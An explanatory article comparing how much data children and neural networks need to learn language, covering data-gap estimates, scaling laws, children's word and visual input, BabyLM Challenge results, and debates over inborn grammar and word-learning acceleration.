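# How much data children and neural networks need to learn, and why the difference matters for AI safety

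## What sample efficiency means and how the data are counted

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is a measure of how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The learner can be a child or a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Interest in comparing children with neural networks grew with large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A child becomes fluent on some tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions. The data gap is the ratio of a model's training data to the data a child receives before reaching comparable skill. Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put it at three to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

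The gap matters for AI safety because much of current AI development depends on large stocks of data. If machines learned from as little data as children do, forecasts that assume AI will keep needing large amounts would have to change. New skills might also spread faster, which would shorten the oversight window, the time between a new capability appearing and its wide use, during which people can test, correct or stop it. Sample efficiency may also matter for how systems cope with distribution shift, a difference between the situations they were trained on and those they meet later. How much would change depends on the size of the gap, and published figures for it differ by factors of a hundred or more.

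### Task, score and starting point

The ratio of machine to human driving experience depends heavily on which miles are counted, even when no one disputes the measurements. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The robotaxi company Waymo has driven roughly 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised driving software. At an assumed 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours for Waymo and 400 million for Tesla, or 400,000 and 20 million times the teenager's practice.

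But these ratios leave out what the teenager learned before driving. A 2026 LessWrong essay replying to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, describes learning to drive as a final adjustment after nearly two decades of general training. Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours. Including them lowers Waymo's ratio to about 86 and Tesla's to about 4,300. Patel anticipates the objection and still finds a difference of three to four orders of magnitude, which fits the Tesla figure better than the Waymo one. Both calculations treat every mile on the road as training data, which it may not be. Neither specifies how well the driver must perform, although a licence examiner and a company about to remove the human driver apply different standards.

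A learner's prior is what it assumes before seeing the data. A prior may be inborn, built in by a designer or left over from earlier learning. A learner with a strong prior has fewer possibilities to rule out, so a few examples can be enough. It already assumes things that a learner with a weak prior has to learn from data.

How sample-efficient a language model appears therefore depends on when the counting begins. A model with random parameters needs an enormous amount of text before it can write a sensible paragraph. Once trained, it can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. Learning a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning. The sample is one example if we count from the prompt, but trillions of tokens if we count from the start of training. The first count measures how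 much data a trained model needs for a new task, while the second includes the data it needed to reach that point. A child's learning can also be counted from different starting points.

Measures of sample efficiency also depend on what counts as a sample. AlphaStar, a program that reached the Grandmaster rank in the video game StarCraft II, first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games. It then played against itself for the equivalent of some 13,300 years, by the LessWrong essay's estimate. This self-play was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by imitation or prediction. Other programs learn a world model, a model of how an environment responds to actions, and can then practise in games simulated by that model. Byrnes argues in a comment on the essay that these imagined games should count as data in comparisons with people, because a person replaying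 a chess game in their head is not attending to anything else, so mental practice replaces sensory input instead of adding to it.

Text raises the same problem, because a model can train on the same words more than once. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), the models made up to 20 passes through as many as 24 million words of family conversation. The largest training run used 24 million words if repeats are left out, or 480 million if they are counted. The figures below for children are total words heard, including repetitions, while those for large models are the published sizes of their training sets.

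### Loss and the scaling law

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so 100 million words make about 133 million tokens. The ratio depends on the text and on how the software splits it. Frank's 24 million words of conversation came to about 47 million tokens, nearly two per word.

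Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The predictions improve over trillions of repetitions.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, averaged over the text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.94, for example, gives a perplexity of about 19, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

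A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of its training data. The most widely used form comes from work that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 on a model named Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text.

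E is the lowest loss any model could reach. It is above zero because even a perfect model with unlimited data could not always predict the next word. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and it shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows. B/D^β is the loss added by having finite data, and it shrinks as the number of tokens, D, grows. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks.

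Frank trained 180 copies of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model, on 18 amounts of family conversation, from half a million to 24 million words. He then tested how well they predicted words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary. The fit gave a floor of about 2.94 and a data term with B about 312 and β about 0.32. With these values, the loss above the floor is roughly 4.7 at half a million words and 1.4 at 24 million. Ten times the data cuts this excess loss roughly in half from any starting point. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 1,300 times the data.

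Rearranging the full formula gives the data a model needs for a chosen loss:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

In this equation, a more sample-efficient learning method would have a lower B or a higher β, so it would reach the same L with a smaller D. If the model is so small that its size penalty alone equals or exceeds L − E, no amount of data will bring it to L. A larger model needs less data, but only down to a limit, because the two penalties add and a larger model reduces only the size penalty.

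Children do not report probabilities for the next token, so the formula applies only to models, and comparing the two requires tests that both can take. Frank (2023) warns that such tests are scarce: researchers often give language models complicated reasoning problems, while psychologists give children simple tasks with a good deal of help, so some of the apparent difference between the learners may come from the tests.

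### How many words children hear

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears from birth to adolescence for enough children to take an average. Researchers sample some hours and extrapolate.

Frank (2023) sets deliberately wide bounds on how many words a person takes in. At the upper bound, a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for much of ten or fifteen years might reach 400 million. At the lower bound, a child who grows up around little talk hears about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five and around 30 million by age 20 without reading.

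Frank's 2026 paper estimates the average number of words children hear using transcripts from 42 children, which give about 1,537 words of adult speech an hour. At twelve waking hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month and 20 million by the third birthday. The paper treats 30 to 40 million as an approximate upper bound at that age. The calculation assumes that adults talk at the same rate whatever the child's age, and four other sets of recordings showed no significant change with age.

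Estimates from automatic recorders are lower. Children aged 2 to 48 months in 329 Denver-area families wore a small recorder for one full day a month, most of them for at least six months. Software estimated how many words adults spoke near the child, including words meant for someone else. Most monthly averages were between 12,000 and 14,000 words per twelve hours. At 13,000 words a day, the total is about 1,080 words an hour, 395,000 a month and 14 million by age three, which is about 30 per cent below Frank's average.

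Part of the difference probably comes from method. The software leaves out overlapping speech, so it undercounts. Some of the transcripts behind Frank's figure come from hour-long home visits, and parents may talk more when an observer is in the room. Neither effect changes the order of magnitude.

For older children the usual figure is 100 million words by about age 13. This round number comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on amounts of text that a child could plausibly encounter. Extending Frank's monthly average to age 13 gives 88 million words, and the Denver average gives 62 million, both excluding reading. At a million words a month, a child would pass 100 million soon after turning eight. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of child-scale training texts in 45 languages, puts the total for learners of English below 100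 million from infancy to maturity. That limit is reasonable for an average child but too low for a child who reads a lot or lives in a talkative household.

The number of words children hear varies widely between families. In Frank's transcripts, a child one standard deviation above the middle hears 1.71 times as many words as a child at the middle, who hears 1.71 times as many as a child one standard deviation below. By age three, the child below the middle has heard 12 million words and the child above it 35 million. *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of two-year-olds in 84 families, found daily counts from 4,228 to 34,418 adult words, an eightfold range, although a single day can be unusually quiet or loud. Averages also differ between studies. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* lists earlier results from 972 to 2,729 words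 an hour.

Children at the low end of this range still learn to talk, and Frank points out that they can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The average child therefore hears more than a child strictly needs for those skills, so a data gap calculated from average input is, if anything, too small.

### How many tokens models read

The training sets of language models have grown quickly. Frank's 2023 article gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and one trillion for Chinchilla. By 2024, two prominent open models, whose parameters anyone can download, had each used about 15 trillion. These were Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. The LessWrong essay that collects these figures still gives 40 trillion as the maximum for open models in 2026. Many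 companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can only guess at the figures for the strongest closed models. Patel's guess is "10s to 100s of trillions".

These totals include computer code and, for several models, text in many languages, so only part of each corpus covers what an English-speaking child learns. They also leave out most of the training that follows pretraining. Patel notes that in reinforcement learning a model may generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, while a student would work through a textbook problem once or twice.

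The table divides two of the open training sets by four estimates of human input, at four thirds of a token per word.

| Learner | Words | Tokens | Ratio at 15 trillion | Ratio at 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech (Frank, 2023) | 6 million | 8 million | 1.9 million | 5 million |
| Three-year-old with average input (Frank, 2026) | 20 million | 27 million | 560,000 | 1.5 million |
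| 13-year-old, BabyLM's round figure | 100 million | 133 million | 110,000 | 300,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot (Frank, 2023) | 400 million | 533 million | 28,000 | 75,000 |

The highest ratio is nearly 180 times the lowest, and most of that difference comes from which person is chosen for the comparison. The highest ratio is also well above Frank's 2023 figure of five orders of magnitude, because developers have since bought, collected and generated more text.

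Patel's inputs do not quite support the headline figure of "close to a million fold". Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, and arrives at about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Ten trillion tokens divided by 200 million is 50,000, and 100 trillion gives 500,000. To reach a million, a model would have to train on 200 trillion tokens. The phrase "100s of trillions" allows for that, but 200 trillion is five times the largest open training set in the table. The 200 million also looks like a count of words, since 2,000 words an hour for fifteen hours a day over eighteen years makes 197 million. Converting it to tokens lowers every ratio by a quarter. A ratio of a few hundred thousand better fits what is publicly known.

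Even that figure compares whole training sets with whole childhoods. A model that has read 40 trillion tokens can write software and summarise case law, but a model needs fewer tokens to match a five-year-old's grammar. To compare sample efficiency, the ratio's numerator should be the number of tokens a model has read when it first matches the child on a particular test, and this number varies by skill.

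### Counting what children see

Words are a small part of the data a child receives. In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that a child takes in more data than a language model once vision is included. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes. A language model of the time was trained on about 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. Before rounding, the child's total is about 57 times the model's.

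The figure of 20 megabytes a second is the weak point. It assumes that two million nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes (80 bits) a second. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate in guinea pigs. They showed films of natural motion to retinas on an array of electrodes and recorded the signals of seven types of ganglion cell, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. The cells averaged 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on their type, which adds up to about 875,000 bits a second for the retina's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells. A human retina has about ten times as many, so at the same rates it would send about 10 million bits a second.

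The LessWrong essay reworks LeCun's estimate on this basis, using 10 bits a second per fibre instead of 80. It multiplies one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2 because the two eyes see largely the same scene. This gives 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before age twelve, the total is 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or about 300 terabytes. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes, so the child still has about four times as much raw data.

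The essay's preferred estimate is a factor of 15, based on counting only the information that remains after ideal compression of the text, about 4 bits per token instead of 16. This treats text and visual input unequally. The retina compresses what it sends, but the essay does not remove the repetition that comes from looking at the same rooms for minutes and hours. The factor of four is therefore the safer estimate.

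LeCun has since lowered his estimate too. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a rate of about one megabyte a second, a twentieth of the earlier one. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his resulting claim that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in all the text on the internet, some 10^14 bytes each. The corrected retinal rate gives nearly the same result, with 86 terabytes by age four against 80 for the text corpus.

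All of these figures depend on where along the visual pathway one counts the bits. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives 10^10 bits a second arriving at the retina, 10^6 leaving it and only 10^4 reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the speed of human thought at about 10 bits a second. One of its illustrations is the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player thinks of an item within a few seconds and twenty yes-or-no answers can single it out from roughly a million. Below are the totals for each rate over the same 200 million waking seconds, next to an 80-terabyte text corpus.

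| Where the count is taken | Bits a second | Total by age twelve, in bits | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 2 × 10^18 | 3,000 times as much |
| Leaving the retina, from Koch and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 4 times as much |
| Leaving the retina, from *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 2 × 10^14 | a third |
| Arriving in the visual cortex | 10^4 | 2 × 10^12 | 1/320 |
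| Conscious thought | 10 | 2 × 10^9 | 1/320,000 |

The output of the retina is probably the fairest place to count, because whatever the brain discards after that point is part of how the learner works. Published estimates of the retina's output rate differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to change whether children or neural networks appear to receive more data. Koch and colleagues also treated each cell's output as independent, but neighbouring cells send some of the same information, so the true total is lower than their sum by an amount they did not estimate.

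The number of bits a learner receives does not measure how much it could learn from them. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall sends billions of bits to a child's brain but teaches the child almost nothing about verbs. Lex Fridman raised a related objection with LeCun in the interview, saying that language is already a compressed product of human thought, so a byte of text may contain more worth learning than a byte of video. Patel notes that people born blind or deaf are as generally intelligent as everyone else, which makes it doubtful that the volume of sensory data explains the gap.

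There is also no agreed way to turn sights and sounds into tokens. Patel puts everything a person senses between birth and adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Dividing 40 trillion by 10 billion gives a ratio of 4,000, and dividing by 100 billion gives 400. The LessWrong essay argues that a twelve-year-old's non-verbal experience, counted in the tokens of a model that handles images and sound, plausibly matches or exceeds an entire frontier training set, in which case the model does not receive more data than the child. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts the child's visual data should also count the images and video used to train current models, which all of these estimates omit.

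## Learning grammar from a child-sized amount of text

Models come closer to people on grammar than on most other skills when both have had a similar amount of language. After training on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 13, the best small models score within three points of adults on a standard test of English grammar. But they reach these scores by training on the same text many times, and most of it comes from subtitles, books and encyclopedias rather than conversations with children.

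### How minimal pairs test grammar

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, so that one is acceptable and the other is not. Linguists use these pairs to find out what speakers know about their language. The pairs also work well for testing language models, because a model needs no instructions. It gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

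*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates subject-verb agreement with "The keys are on the table". A test would pair this with the incorrect "The keys is on the table" and check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. A model that predicts the next word calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. "The keys" has the same probability in both sentences, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose the model then gives "are" a probability of 0.10 and "is" 0.01, and gives "on the table" 0.02 after "are" and 0.03 after "is". The products are 0.002 and 0.0003, so the correct sentence is nearly seven times as probable. The model would get the same credit if it were only 1.01 times as probable, and guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

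Harder pairs put a distracting word between the subject and the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet", which is singular, so a model that had only learned which words tend to appear next to each other would choose "is".

The most widely used collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Zorro is a similar collection of 46,000 pairs on 13 grammatical phenomena. It uses a small vocabulary so that it can test models trained on speech to children.

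### The BabyLM Challenge from 2023 to 2026

The BabyLM Challenge has two main limits on training text, 10 million and 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) equates the smaller limit with the first two to five years of life, but at Frank's average rate a child would reach it at about 18 months. The text that the organisers supplied for the first round was 31 per cent film subtitles and only 5 per cent speech to children, because few transcripts of such speech exist.

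In that round, in 2023, 31 teams submitted 162 models. ELC-BERT won at both text limits. Most language models pass text through a stack of layers, each working on what the layers below have produced. In ELC-BERT, each layer can give a different weight to each earlier layer's output. It scored 85 per cent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words and 80 per cent after 10 million. Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, scored 84 per cent after training on two trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as much text as ELC-BERT's 100 million words.

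The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage. It reached 86.1 per cent with 100 million words, 2.5 points below people, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). Its training text was even less like a child's. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, calculate that only about 19 per cent was transcribed speech and 10 per cent speech to children. Two thirds came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model that was trained on far more than 100 million words.

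For 2025 the organisers limited every entry to ten passes over its training text. They also retrained GPT-BERT under the same limit as a baseline (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). No entry trained on 100 million words beat it. The winner on language tasks was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts blanked out. It averaged 58.4 across the tasks, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. At 10 million words the winner scored 58.3, one point above GPT-BERT. During its training, words the model predicted poorly were hidden more often than easy ones. On BLiMP alone, some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

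The 2025 round also included a test with invented words, in which a model has to choose a past tense for a verb such as "veed". Scores on this test began to rise only after the first 10 to 50 million words of training, while BLiMP scores rose throughout. These models seem to take longer to learn which endings go on unfamiliar words than to learn to choose between sentences made of familiar ones.

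The fourth round, held with the EMNLP conference in 2026, kept the ten-pass limit. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a multilingual track, for which BabyLM chose English, Dutch and Chinese. On 8 September, Yang and colleagues recorded the public leaderboard for models trained on 10 million words. Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that carries out research on its own, had developed the model with the highest overall score. The ten entries they list scored between 67 and 73 per cent on BLiMP. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports July BLiMP scores for two of the organisers' reference models, 65.2 per cent for a plain GPT-2 and 71.7 per cent for a version of GPT-BERT.

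| Model | Different words | Passes | BLiMP, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | – | – | 88.6 |
| Llama 2 | about 1.5 trillion | – | 84 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100 million | no limit | 86.1 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 100 million | over 450 | 85 |
| Best reference model, 2023 | 100 million | 20 | 75 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 10 million | over 2,000 | 80 |
| Best reference model, 2023 | 10 million | 20 | 63 |
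| Ten leaderboard entries, 2026 | 10 million | at most 10 | 67 to 73 |

The organisers changed the training text and rewrote the testing software between rounds, so only the larger differences between years mean much. Models trained on 10 million words scored lower in 2026 than ELC-BERT did in 2023, most likely because of the limit on passes through the text. The 2026 entries still beat the 2023 reference model while making half as many passes, so designs have improved.

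There are still few results in other languages. The multilingual track draws on BabyBabelLM, whose collections range from 100 million words for the best-documented languages to one million for the least. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports scores of 81.7 per cent on a Dutch set of minimal pairs and 78.6 per cent on a Chinese one, both after 50 million words. These tests differ from BLiMP, and the scores cannot be used to rank the languages by difficulty. Bazin and colleagues add that the Dutch text contains very little speech, whereas BabyBabelLM's text for many of the smallest languages is almost all speech.

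### Repeated passes and the size of the gap

ELC-BERT made 450 passes over 100 million words, so it read 45 billion words in total. The first two rounds did not count repeated passes. The organisers argued that people also mentally review what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody had justified treating recall as equivalent to rereading the full text, and Warstadt and colleagues themselves concede that hundreds of passes are not a realistic model of a child.

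The data gap for grammar depends on whether repeated readings of the same text count. If we count the text once, ELC-BERT trained on about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, so the ratio of model to child is about one. If we count every reading, the ratio is 450. The second figure is the closer comparison because the estimates for children also count repetitions. Children may also rehearse speech silently, but no one knows how much. Even 450 is far below the ratio of 110,000 for a whole modern training set.

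Both ratios use adults' scores. An average three-year-old has heard about 20 million words, so the ratios would be five times as high if a child that age could pass the same items, which is doubtful for the rarer constructions.

More passes over the text also mean more computation. In 2024, the entries that used the most computation tended to score highest. After passes were limited, Charpentier and colleagues found a positive link between computation and score only in a separate track where models learned from a larger teacher model. Extra computation seems to have helped mainly by letting models reread the text.

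### Putting simple sentences first

Children hear short, simple sentences first and more complicated ones as they grow. If that order helps them learn, copying it should help a model. This approach, called curriculum learning, was the most popular in the first round, where 13 of the 31 teams tried it. They sorted text by sentence length, word rarity or grammatical complexity, and some gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. One team compared many versions and won an award for the thoroughness of its negative result.

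Curriculum learning was again the most common approach in 2025, with slightly better results than before. Ordering the training examples helped when the order was based on the model's behaviour, such as how much each example changed its predictions. But the benefit came from grouping examples with similar effects rather than from going from easy to hard. However, some models with fewer than 200 million parameters improved when they were trained on simplified versions of texts before the originals.

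These results make it unlikely that the order of a child's input explains much of the gap, at least for a learner that has only text. They are weaker evidence about children. A toddler cannot yet hold a long sentence in memory, so hearing simple sentences first may help a toddler in a way that it does not help a network, which can process long sentences from the start of training.

### Training on recordings from children's homes

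BabyLM entrants mostly train on text that no toddler would hear, but other researchers use recordings of real families. In 2024 Yulu Qin, Wentao Wang and Brenden Lake trained several kinds of network on transcripts of speech heard by three children, with about 200,000 tokens per child. The networks learned to group words by grammatical category and meaning and became sensitive to some grammatical contrasts, with similar results for all three children. But the recordings came from separate studies with different methods, which made it hard to say why networks learned more from one child's data than from another's.

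In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained language models on automatic transcripts of recordings from a single project, BabyView, in which children aged 6 to 36 months wore a camera at home. Twenty English-speaking families supplied between 1,000 and 725,000 tokens each. The total, 2.8 million tokens, is at most about five months of an average child's input. The models were two versions of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT, with 30 to 124 million parameters. The researchers ran each training setup five times from different random starting points, and removed test items containing words that never occurred in the recordings.

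The results for the largest GPT-2 were:

| Test | One family (142,000 tokens on average) | All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Zorro) | 55.2 per cent | 67.1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Similarity of word meanings, correlation with people's ratings | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Inheriting properties, such as a new kind of bird having a bird's traits | 50.1 per cent | 50.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
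| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50.2 per cent | 50.1 per cent | 50 per cent |

Grammar improved by 12 points with 20 times the data. Knowledge of word meanings improved a little, and world knowledge did not improve. The other three models showed the same pattern.

More text can help with meaning, depending on what the text contains. When Feng and colleagues trained models on up to 200 million words of conversations between children and carers generated by GPT-4, all four scores rose steadily each time they multiplied the amount of data. They suggest that talk at home may hold too little information about the wider world. Transcripts also leave out the setting, such as the stove next to a child who hears "mind, it's hot". Progress on world knowledge is slow at larger data budgets too. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest EWoK score on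 the 2026 leaderboard for 100 million words was 59.5 per cent.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) used 4.67 million words from a larger release of the same recordings. For the main comparisons, Feng and Frank trained GPT-2 models with 13.9 and 91.6 million parameters on 25,000 words or more, and compared them with a much simpler program that only counts which words tend to follow the previous four. The larger GPT-2 predicted new speech better than the counting program only after training on 800,000 to 1.6 million words, or 400,000 to 800,000 with better training settings. A single power law also failed to fit the losses across the range from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, so the scaling law that describes larger training runs may not extend down to the amount of speech a toddler hears in the first months.

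Feng and Frank found that the source of the training text affected models' prediction of speech more clearly than their grammar. In one experiment they trained 144 models, each on 100,000 words from one of 16 children. Every child's models predicted speech in that child's home better than speech in other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95 per cent of this advantage came from the 6 per cent of test words that were absent from the training sample, such as names and household terms. Grammar scores on Zorro hardly differed between children. In another experiment they kept the total at 100,000 words but drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Prediction of speech from the whole group improved with each increase in the number of children, while grammar scores showed no clear trend. A repeat with 250,000 words gave mixed results for grammar, so a small benefit from using more children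 remains possible.

An average score can also hide what a model has learned. After training on 25,000 words, the larger GPT-2 scored 59.4 per cent on Zorro, up from 48.4 per cent before training. The gain came from items that depend on particular words or their close neighbours, and agreement in general did not improve. With more text, models learned grammar better from the home recordings than from invented dialogue, but much of that lead came from the rules for words like "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar word nearby.

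The kind of text also matters in the BabyLM setting. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares small models trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text with models trained on the same amount of text from the encyclopedia Britannica. The models trained on BabyLM text scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP, while those trained on Britannica scored 17 to 22 points higher on keeping track of objects that move between boxes.

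### Whether grammar needs inborn rules

Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars. Yet children settle on the same intricate rules within a few years, mostly without anyone telling them which sentences are wrong. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with limits on the grammars they consider, a strong prior specific to language that he called Universal Grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

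Questions are the classic example. A child who hears "The dog is barking" and "Is the dog barking?" could conclude that you form a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "The dog that is barking can swim", which the first rule turns into "Is the dog that barking can swim?". Children do not seem to make this mistake, and according to the argument they hear too few sentences of the right kind to have learned to avoid it.

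Nobody builds grammatical rules into language models, so if one learns grammar from a child-sized text, the evidence for those rules must have been in the text. Repetition seriously weakens the comparison of sample efficiency, but it matters much less here because the 450th pass contains no sentence that was missing from the first. ELC-BERT's scores are therefore evidence against the strongest form of Chomsky's claim, that no learner could extract the rules from so few sentences without a prior specific to language.

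ELC-BERT also did well on a test of whether a model tends to learn grammatical or superficial rules. Warstadt and colleagues describe training a model to sort sentences into two groups when both kinds of rule fit the examples. If "The big dog barked" belongs in one group and "A dog barked" in the other, the rule could be grammatical (whether the sentence contains an adjective) or superficial (whether it contains "the"). The model then sorts new sentences such as "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the", and its choices show which rule it learned. Scores range from −1, for always following the superficial rule, to 1, for always following the grammatical one. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Earlier models had needed more than a billion words to score above zero.

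Defenders of inborn grammar reply that a test score is not the same as competence, the knowledge that lets a speaker produce and understand new sentences. Bazin and colleagues, who take no side on inborn grammar, collect several reasons for caution. The tests only require a model to rank two sentences, whereas people can judge a sentence on its own. The probability a model gives a sentence also depends heavily on what the sentence means, so a preference for one sentence over another may not reflect grammar at all. And many of the best BabyLM entries are built to fill gaps using the words on both sides, which people don't do when they speak.

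Warstadt and colleagues answer that linguists devised minimal pairs to reveal grammatical knowledge, and that scores this close to human ones "reflect genuine grammatical generalizations". This is a reasonable answer, since accepting minimal pairs as evidence about people but rejecting them for models would be inconsistent, and the two sentences in a well-made pair mean nearly the same thing. But the scores cover only the constructions in the test, and a model can have a high average while using the wrong rule for any one of them.

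In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children, and tested them on questions like the one about the swimming dog. The networks more often behaved as if they had learned to move the first auxiliary than the one in the main clause. Chomsky's argument predicts this error for a learner that gets the kind of language children hear but lacks the right prior.

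These experiments weaken the case for inborn grammar rules but do not refute it. A general-purpose learner can learn most of the English grammar in BLiMP from 100 million words of mixed text, but no model has done as well with 20 or 30 million words of ordinary family talk. The successful designs also have built-in priors, since researchers chose them from hundreds of candidates partly for their scores on these tests. Evolution could have selected among brains in a similar way without building any grammar rules into them.

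A more decisive experiment would train a model on a few years of real speech to children, with few repetitions, and test whether it learns the main-clause rule for questions. The text for this already exists, since CHILDES contains about 29 million words of English, roughly what an average child has heard by age four.

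## Learning words

As children get older, they need to hear a new word fewer times to learn it. Language models don't improve in this way, according to Frank's 2026 study. If that is right, part of the gap between how much data children and models need to learn words comes from a change in how children learn during their first three years. Other researchers have tested how many word meanings a network can learn from what one child sees and hears, and what children and models learn from encountering a word once or twice.

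### Buckets and drops

Psychologists often describe word learning as accumulation. Each word is like a bucket that gains a drop whenever the child hears the word, and the child knows the word once the bucket is full. Some words have bigger buckets, for instance because their meanings are more abstract.

Vocabulary can grow explosively even if every drop is the same size, because many buckets of similar size will fill at about the same time. A count of the words a child says therefore can't show whether learning itself speeds up. To find out, Frank gives each child an ability, θ, that changes with age, t:

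θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

Here a₀ is a reference age of 18 months, and ξ is how efficiently the child learns at that age. H is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365 for every child. The exponent κ sets how fast ability grows with age. Each word also has a difficulty, δ. The odds that a child says the word (the probability that the child says it divided by the probability that the child doesn't) are e^(θ − δ), which works out as:

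odds = H × e^(ξ − δ) × (t/a₀)^κ

The odds therefore grow as t^κ. The model assumes that children hear speech at a constant rate, so a child of twice the age has heard twice as many words. If κ is 1, each word heard adds the same amount to the odds, so doubling the age doubles them. If κ is above 1, words heard later add more. At κ = 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2^10.6, or about 1,550. A child with a 10 per cent chance of saying a particular word at 18 months would have a 13 per cent chance at 24 months if κ is 1, and a 70 per cent chance if κ is 10.6.

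### Estimates for children and for GPT-2

Frank fitted this formula to vocabulary checklists on which parents had marked the words their child said. The data covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, with at least three checklists per child, in three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 in one English dataset to 13.3 in the Norwegian one. With κ fixed at 1, the formula fitted badly. It predicted that children would be 254 months old, or about 21 years, before half of them said some of the checklist words.

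The formula also predicted checklists it had not been fitted to. For each of 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists, Frank used five to predict the next. For 92 per cent of the children, the predictions were better with a single shared κ estimated from the data than with κ fixed at 1. Estimating a separate κ for each child did not improve the predictions, so the evidence for acceleration is much stronger for children in general than for any particular child.

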